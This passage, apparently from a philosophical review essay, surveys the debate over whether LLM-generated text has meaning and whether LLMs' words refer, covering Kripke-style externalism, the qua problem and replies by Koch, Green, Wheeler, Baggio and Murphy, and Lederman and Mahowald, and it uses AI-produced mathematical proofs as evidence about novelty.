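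Stone and Stojnić take the opposite view. They agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that a sentence needs such intentions to be meaningful, even when a person produces it. In one of their examples, someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The sentence is false, and would lose the speaker a point in a quiz, even though the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". In another, a doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for a child at school. If the nurse then carries out a test at 4pm, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

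On their account, the word a person utters depends on which item the mind selects from its store of words, and on that item's history. The selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong, which is why people say "tennis bat" when they mean "tennis racket". They argue that something similar happens in an LLM. During training, the model comes to represent "racket" differently near "serve" than near "din", because this helps it predict the next word.

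An LLM first encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. Later steps adjust the numbers to fit the surrounding words. This is a problem for one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments, in which they claim that the vector is the same for both kinds of bat. The adjustment is not an intention to talk about animals, but it means that the program contains something that could distinguish the two uses.

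The slips of the tongue are less decisive than they seem, because a person who says "rats" for "cats" still intends to speak English, and so does the doctor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could stop requiring a specific intention for each word and still require that the speaker intend to use the language. Stone and Stojnić in effect reply with the example of a chess program. Its output counts as chess moves because its designers made it act in accordance with the rules, even though the program does not intend to follow them.

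The comparison is persuasive. An LLM's developers want it to produce English and have trained it on English, which seems enough to distinguish its sentences from the ant's trail, even though it doesn't make anybody the speaker of a particular sentence. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly suggests that communicative intentions may be one way for text to get meaning and that LLM text gets it in another way. So LLM text probably does keep its sentence meaning, at least where the wording and the conversation settle which meaning applies.

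Ostertag may not have to deny this. In the commentary he wrote that LLM text is not "meaningful in the way that humanly-produced inscriptions and utterances are meaningful", which allows it to be meaningful in some other way. His defense of Russell had relied on the difference between what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker means by them. But his subtitle refers to an "illusion of content", and in 2025 he cited the commentary as one reason to doubt that such texts are meaningful. The weaker claim, that nobody means anything by them, is much easier to defend. It also fits his concern about trust, since journal readers rely on the author to believe what the article says.

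### Whether the novelty is in the reader's eye

Ostertag also claimed in the abstract that any appearance of coherence or novelty in AUTOGEN's drafts was solely "in the eye of the beholder". He took the phrase from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. Even if nobody means anything by the text, it does not follow that its coherence or novelty is only apparent. A chess program can find a winning move that nobody has played before, and the move is new whether or not the program meant anything by it.

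Mathematics is a good test because a proof either works or doesn't. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A known method computes the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent, although its formula looks simpler.

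The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that, for large *n*, the permanent needs at least about

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations, where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial *n*^k is the same as exp(*k* log *n*), and either power of log *n* eventually exceeds *k* log *n*, however large *k* is. So no polynomial number of operations is enough.

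Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's 70-page paper lists Claude as its only author. The paper comes with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. OpenAI's proof also has a formal version. Lean's check involves no charitable interpretation, so an argument that only seemed coherent would have failed.

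The novelty is equally hard to attribute to readers. Nobody had proved the conjecture in 47 years, and the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had mastered, as Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

Another result came a day later. The best possible method for multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers takes roughly *n*^ω operations, and mathematicians had wanted to know the value of ω since the late 1960s. OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the answer was 2. Charitable readers might read their own ideas into a vague text, but they could hardly have supplied this result themselves.

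Ostertag was writing about GPT-3, and he may have been right about AUTOGEN's drafts. The AUTOGEN team acknowledged that their models struggled to produce novel and creative ideas. But his reason was that an LLM has no communicative intentions, which would apply equally to the models of 2026. Those models have produced new and coherent mathematics, even if they lack such intentions.

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, but people have to judge whether the formal statement expresses Valiant's conjecture. The proofs also do not show that anybody intended a reader to believe the conclusion, so they do not settle whether Claude meant anything by its paper. Ostertag could therefore give up the claim about novelty and keep the claim about communicative intentions.

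However, the paper complicates the AUTOGEN team's suggestion that vetting gives the text its meaning. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, and they presumably meant the main result when they announced it. But when the paper came out, no mathematician had checked the whole proof. It is odd to suppose that a lemma on page 50 had no content until someone approved it, especially when a formal version of the argument was already available.

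Proofs also require unusually little trust, because a reader can check the steps without knowing anything about the author. Most scientific papers require more. When a clinical paper reports that forty patients took part and three dropped out, there is no way to confirm this from the text, so readers have to take somebody's word for it.

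## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over whether LLMs' words refer

Ostertag's 2023 commentary was about the meaning of whole texts. His next paper on LLMs, in 2025, was about whether single words refer.

The paper replies to *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), by the philosopher Mandelkern and the linguist Linzen, both at New York University. They argued that an LLM's words may well refer, because people were already using those words to refer when they wrote the training text. They did not ask whether the LLM itself refers. A word can refer to one thing while its user refers to another, as in Kripke's case of a speaker who mistakes another man for Jones and calls him "Jones".

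### Words with a history

An LLM that has learned only from text has never seen or tasted an apple. It receives strings of symbols, whose arrangement does not determine what they stand for. Sceptics conclude that its word "apple" cannot refer to apples. Mandelkern and Linzen replied that these strings are words with histories, which connect them to apples even if the LLM has no access to those histories.

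Mandelkern and Linzen's main example is Luke, who is taking a logic class and has never heard of Giuseppe Peano. He reads a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and texts the news to a friend. The claim is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano, so Luke's word "Peano" must refer to Peano. As in Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt, the speaker's only substantial belief about the man he names is true of someone else. Mandelkern and Linzen concluded that Luke's word refers to Peano through its history, since he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If an LLM trains on the same article and produces the same sentence, its word has that history too.

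They took their other main example from Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, which people there also call "water". Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about the liquid around them, yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The reference seems to differ because the word's history involved H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

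Mandelkern and Linzen did not claim to have settled whether LLMs' words refer. They thought that a word's history counts only if its user belongs to the community that uses it, and their provisional reason for including LLMs was that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways. They rejected demanding versions of the objection that reference requires an intention, since small children refer to things without thinking about reference. But they allowed that a speaker may need an implicit intention to use a word as the community does, and they left open whether LLMs can have one.

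Their closing example does not help answer that question. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to converse through it, and his "Peano" does seem to refer to Peano. This is good evidence that speakers can refer to things without direct contact with the world. But Izzy is a human being who sends messages like "Get me out of here!", so it is natural to suppose that he has intentions.

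### The intention that Kripke required

Ostertag began his reply with Kripke's condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. He pointed out that Kripke was careful to avoid causal language when describing how a name passes from one person to the next. So anyone who appeals to a word's history but leaves out speakers' intentions has departed from Kripke. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same objection to Mandelkern and Linzen.

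This does not show that LLMs' words fail to refer. LLMs might have the intention Kripke required, or he might have been wrong to require it, as Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued. Ostertag was arguing against what he called naive externalism, the view that a word's history fixes its reference by itself, with no need for intentions or beliefs. If that were true, we could skip asking whether LLMs have the intention and whether Kripke was right to require it. Ostertag acknowledged that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse naive externalism, but they write that the natural histories of words are "what grounds reference", and he took them to see the view as a promising route.

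Mandelkern and Linzen already knew of Ostertag's doubts about LLMs' intentions, for which they cite his unpublished 2024 manuscript, "Large language models and externalism about reference: Some negative results". Judging by its title, the manuscript was probably a forerunner of his 2025 reply. Ostertag thanked Mandelkern for comments on a draft of the reply.

### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

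Ostertag's main argument relies on a theory of explanation on which asking why something happened always means asking why it happened rather than something else. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only one in ten of them. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan do not. The explanation is that John had untreated syphilis and they did not. The syphilis is a difference maker, a factor present in John's case and absent from theirs. If José had also had untreated syphilis, it would not explain why John got paresis and José did not.

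Ostertag granted that naive externalists can explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since only H2O is in the history of the word, at least if there is no XYZ anywhere near Earth. But they should also be able to explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of H2O contains oxygen, so whenever people used the word for a lake or a glass of water, oxygen was there as well. The word's history includes both, and therefore does not explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen.

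Ostertag considered four ways to find a difference, which he labelled A1 to A4:

1. A1 is that the use of "water" traces back to H2O and not to oxygen. This is false, because a causal line that leads back to H2O also leads back to the oxygen in it. Adding that the line ends in a naming ceremony does not help, since oxygen was present at that too.
2. A2 is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" just when they are in the presence of H2O. But on all those occasions the chemists are also in the presence of oxygen.
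3. A3 is that chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure samples of H2O, and have no such rule about pure samples of oxygen. This would be a real difference, but chemists do not follow the rule. They also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure.
4. A4 is that chemists follow the rule in purely scientific communication, and that ordinary speakers defer only to what they say there. Ostertag doubted that speakers could defer to just the right uses without the beliefs and abilities that naive externalists do without. He also cited Michael Weisberg's observation that chemists' usage varies even at work. A request for more water for a warm bath allows the normal mix of isotopes, but in a study that is sensitive to isotopes the same word calls for something else.

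These repairs fail, but a naive externalist could try a better one. People breathe oxygen all day and do not call the air "water". The word's history includes the times people withheld it as well as the times they applied it, and together these seem to favour H2O. Ostertag could answer that telling water from air is the kind of ability that naive externalists say reference does not depend on. That is a fair reply to the view as he defined it, but the people in the word's history had this ability, and it is not obvious that an LLM needs it too.

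In a footnote, Ostertag discussed the objection that "Why does 'water' refer to H2O?" may have no hidden contrast, in which case a good answer need not also explain why the word does not refer to oxygen. He replied that his point does not depend on the theory of contrasts. Once everyone in a conversation knows that the history of "water" also leads back to oxygen, saying that it leads back to H2O no longer seems explanatory. He said this was an appeal to intuition, and it is a reasonable one. But Mandelkern and Linzen had asked why the word refers to different things on Earth and Twin Earth, and their answer to that question is a good one. They had also written, more cautiously, that history can "largely determine" what a word refers to.

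Ostertag concluded that if LLMs can have referential intentions, or if deference to others' usage is not essential to reference, then nothing in principle prevents LLMs' words from referring. He doubted that either condition holds, but he claimed to have shown only that there is no easy argument that LLMs' words refer, not that they fail to refer.

He contrasted this with a conditional he attributed to Mandelkern and Linzen: if naive externalism is true, there is no principled obstacle to LLMs' words referring. He doubted the conditional itself, which is puzzling, because if history alone fixed what a word refers to, and an LLM's words had the right history, they would refer. The oxygen problem looks more like a reason to reject naive externalism than to doubt the conditional.

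### The same problem for people

The oxygen problem is a form of the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". The sample in front of whoever first named water was H2O, but it was also a liquid, a drink and something that contained oxygen. Something has to determine which of these the word "water" stands for. Proper names raise the same problem, because someone who points at a kitten and says "Let's call her Misty" is also pointing at part of the kitten.

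The problem also arises for human speakers. When people say "water", they refer to water and not to oxygen, although the history of their word includes both. A common proposal is that the first users had a general kind of thing in mind, such as a liquid, and meant the word to apply to whatever was the same liquid as their sample.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), accepts that the people who introduce such a word may need an intention of this sort, but he points out that LLMs mostly learn words already in use. A child who learns "water" today does not have to rule out oxygen, because earlier speakers have already done so. If children can rely on earlier speakers for this, perhaps LLMs can too.

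The oxygen problem is therefore a strong objection to a theory that leaves intentions out of a word's history altogether, but a much weaker one to the view that people fixed the reference and LLMs inherit it. Mandelkern and Linzen may have had something like this view in mind when they wrote of "histories of referential use". Kripke's condition might still separate an LLM from a child, since the child presumably intends to use the word as other people do.

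### Whether design can replace the intention

Koch assumes that LLMs have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. People mostly use names automatically, so once a speaker has learned a name, it is enough that they do not intend to use it differently. When the speaker first picks up the name, something has to ensure that they will go on using it as others do. A person's intention does this, and Koch argues that an LLM's design does it too, because developers build LLMs to use words as they are used in the training texts. Kripke wanted to rule out cases where someone decides to call their aardvark "Napoleon", which an LLM without intentions cannot do.

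*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the field, cites Ostertag for the problem about intentions and presents Koch's argument as one of several answers to it. Another is Jessica Pepp's view that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name. The survey's account of the dispute does not include the oxygen problem or any answer from Mandelkern and Linzen.

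Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to Koch's claim that LLMs apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. LLMs represent words as vectors based on statistics, which may be nothing like what people do. Green also says that an LLM cannot look at a beach ball and call it red, as a person can, though this example is dated because many chatbots now accept images. Koch seems to answer the objection adequately in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* He replies that he was describing what developers build LLMs to do, not how LLMs do it, and that the point of Kripke's theory was to allow that people can refer to things they cannot recognise.

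Green also thinks a simpler argument shows that LLMs' words refer. It relies on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language and grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. If dust happened to settle in the shape of those letters, it would not form words. Green argues that LLMs perform phatic acts because they are sensitive to grammar, so their words have their usual meanings. This argument would apply to words like "every" and "not" as well as names.

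Koch has two objections. The first is that phatic acts need intentions too. A person whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not uttered the word. The second is that sensitivity to grammar cannot connect a name to its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have it, he has not referred to that person.

The second objection is stronger. Green could reply that "Peano", unlike a made-up name, already has a bearer in the language that LLMs learn, but that reply again relies on the word's history to explain why it refers. The first objection is awkward for Koch, because if an LLM's design can replace the intention to use "Peano" as others do, it is unclear why it could not also replace the intention to speak English.

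Samuel Wheeler agrees with Koch that design matters but denies that LLMs join any chain of communication. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* he compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, a count that would be the same whatever Kant meant. He thinks LLMs' words refer because the designers intended the models to produce true sentences, and succeeded. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" likewise states a truth without having any intentions.

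The comparison with counting is not very convincing. An LLM's output about Columbus depends on what people wrote about him, and it would probably give a different place of death if they had. The designers' intentions also do not seem to be enough by themselves. OpenAI's engineers presumably wanted the model to use names as English speakers do, but that makes the model's "Peano" refer to Peano only because English speakers already used the name for him. So Wheeler's account needs the history of the name, much as Koch's needs the design, and the two accounts are more alike than Wheeler suggests.

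### Words without the right kind of history

Even if LLMs can inherit the reference of "Peano", many words do not work like names. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a 2024 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, ask what object the history of "democracy" or "love" could lead back to. Words like "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and it is unclear where an LLM is. Baggio and Murphy accept that the argument from history applies to names and words like "water", but say this class is narrow. This fairly limits the argument's scope, though Mandelkern and Linzen discussed only such words and did not claim that all words work the same way.

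Baggio and Murphy also reject the theory behind the argument. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of speakers and listeners. On their view, it is people who refer, not the words they use, and LLMs lack the intentions and mental structures that referring requires. Luke's text message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and the difference lies in what the reader assumes about its source.

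This part of their reply is hard to reconcile with their concession about names. It also does not single out LLMs' words, since Luke's "Peano" would not refer either. But Baggio and Murphy still want to assess LLMs' output for truth, so that they can say, for example, that an LLM's biography of Peano contains errors. They therefore suggest that the output can be about Peano, or about electrons, even though neither the LLM nor its words refer to them. This keeps most of what people wanted from reference, but it needs an account of what makes the text about Peano and not somebody else, for which the history of his name is an obvious candidate.

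New names are a harder case for the idea of inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, first defend the view that LLMs are like photocopiers or printing presses, whose output gets its meaning from what people wrote. They then point out that LLMs can use new names for new things. For example, an LLM can draw a picture with keyboard characters and make up names for its parts. No one has used these names before, so there is no earlier reference to inherit.

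Lederman and Mahowald suggest that LLMs may have beliefs, desires and intentions. They consider a theory on which a system has such attitudes if attributing them best explains its behaviour. If the theory is right, the "if" part of Ostertag's conditional could be true. Ostertag might object that these would be intentions "by courtesy", which exist only because observers find it useful to attribute them. But the same would be true of people's intentions on this theory, so he would have to reject it for people too. Pepp proposes a less demanding explanation, that an LLM needs only a basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which might come from processing the picture it has just made.
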